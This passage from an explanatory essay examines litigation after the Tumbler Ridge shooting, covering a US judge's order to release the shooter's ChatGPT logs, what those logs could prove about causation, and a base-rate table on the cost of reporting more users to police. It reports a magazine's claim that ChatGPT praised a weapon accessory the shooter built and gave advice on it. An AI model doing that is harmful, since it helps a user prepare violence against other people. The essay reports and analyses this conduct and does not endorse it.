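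Altman's apology for not alerting the police bears only on the first link. He has no special knowledge of how Canadian officers would have responded or whether Van Rootselaar would have found other guns, so even a much fuller apology would be weak evidence about the other links. The best witnesses would be police officers who handle such reports. In March, Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). If the police recorded what followed each resulting referral, the court would have better evidence than guesses about the second and third links.

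The apology doesn't cover the company's separate failure to find the second account in time. If its messages showed a developing plan, a report in January might have prompted a faster response than one in June. The families would first have to show that a careful company would have found the account in time.

### What the chat logs can prove

On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that Van Rootselaar's chat logs be released on December 8. OpenAI had cited the police investigation, provincial privacy law and a US law on electronic communications as reasons for secrecy. Corley found no compelling reason for it, and neither the police nor the province had asked for it, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She withheld conversations about weapons and explosives for now and told the parties to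 propose a way of filing them under seal. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI is separately challenging a demand by British Columbia's privacy commissioner for documents.

Some of the contents have already leaked. The magazine Mother Jones, citing unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT praised a weapon accessory Van Rootselaar had made and later gave advice on it. Corley wrote that a central issue is how the chatbot responded to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems.

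The full logs could show who first raised the idea of violence, whether ChatGPT discouraged it, and whether its replies became more permissive over time. If her attack closely matched the chatbot's advice, that would be evidence of assistance, as it was in *Rice*. The logs would also show what OpenAI's reviewers could have read in June 2025, which could help settle whether she had made a credible threat or named a target.

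The public won't at first have the conversations about weapons, which are the most relevant to whether the product helped with the killing. People who read the other messages will also know that a killing followed, so messages that may have resembled thousands of others at the time can now look like an obvious warning. A fair test would mix the June messages with those of other flagged users who harmed nobody, and ask experienced reviewers which accounts they would report.

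Chat logs cannot show what Van Rootselaar would have done without ChatGPT. She may have lied to it, and ChatGPT may have repeated what she had already heard from someone else. Investigators would need to compare the dates of her chats with those of her messages to Bryant, her searches and her purchases. If an idea appears first in her chats and soon afterward in her plans, ChatGPT is a plausible source of it. Even then, Bryant and ChatGPT could both be but-for causes.

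### The cost of reporting more people

If OpenAI reported every user who describes violence, most of the people it reported would be harmless. Even a very accurate system would have this problem, because future killers are so rare. For example, if a chatbot has a billion users and 100 of them will attempt a mass killing this year, that is one user in 10 million.

| Rule for reporting | Future attackers reported | Other people reported | Other people per attacker |
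|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: catches half of attackers and wrongly reports one in a million others | 50 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Loose: catches 90 percent and wrongly reports one in 10,000 others | 90 | 100,000 | 1,111 |

The loose rule identifies 40 more attackers, but it also flags 99,000 more people who would have hurt nobody. If reporting an attacker prevents the attack half the time, about 5,000 more harmless people are reported for each additional attack prevented.

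Some people would accept many mistaken reports to prevent an attack on a school. Whether they should depends partly on how the police respond. A phone call to a novelist is a small intrusion, but sending armed officers to the door of someone who is delusional can lead to another death. Many of the people reported would have described frightening thoughts because they wanted help. The police also have limited time. If they receive 100,000 reports instead of 1,000, they may investigate each one less thoroughly and miss an attacker they would have stopped under the strict rule.

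Short of reporting a user to the police, a company can have the chatbot try to calm the user, alert a minor's parents if their accounts are linked, or do more to keep a banned user from returning. These measures intrude less on everyone else, but they leave the decision with the company, and a ban may only move a dangerous person to another service where nobody is watching. OpenAI could help others judge when it should report a user by publishing how many users it reports each year and how often the police found a real danger.
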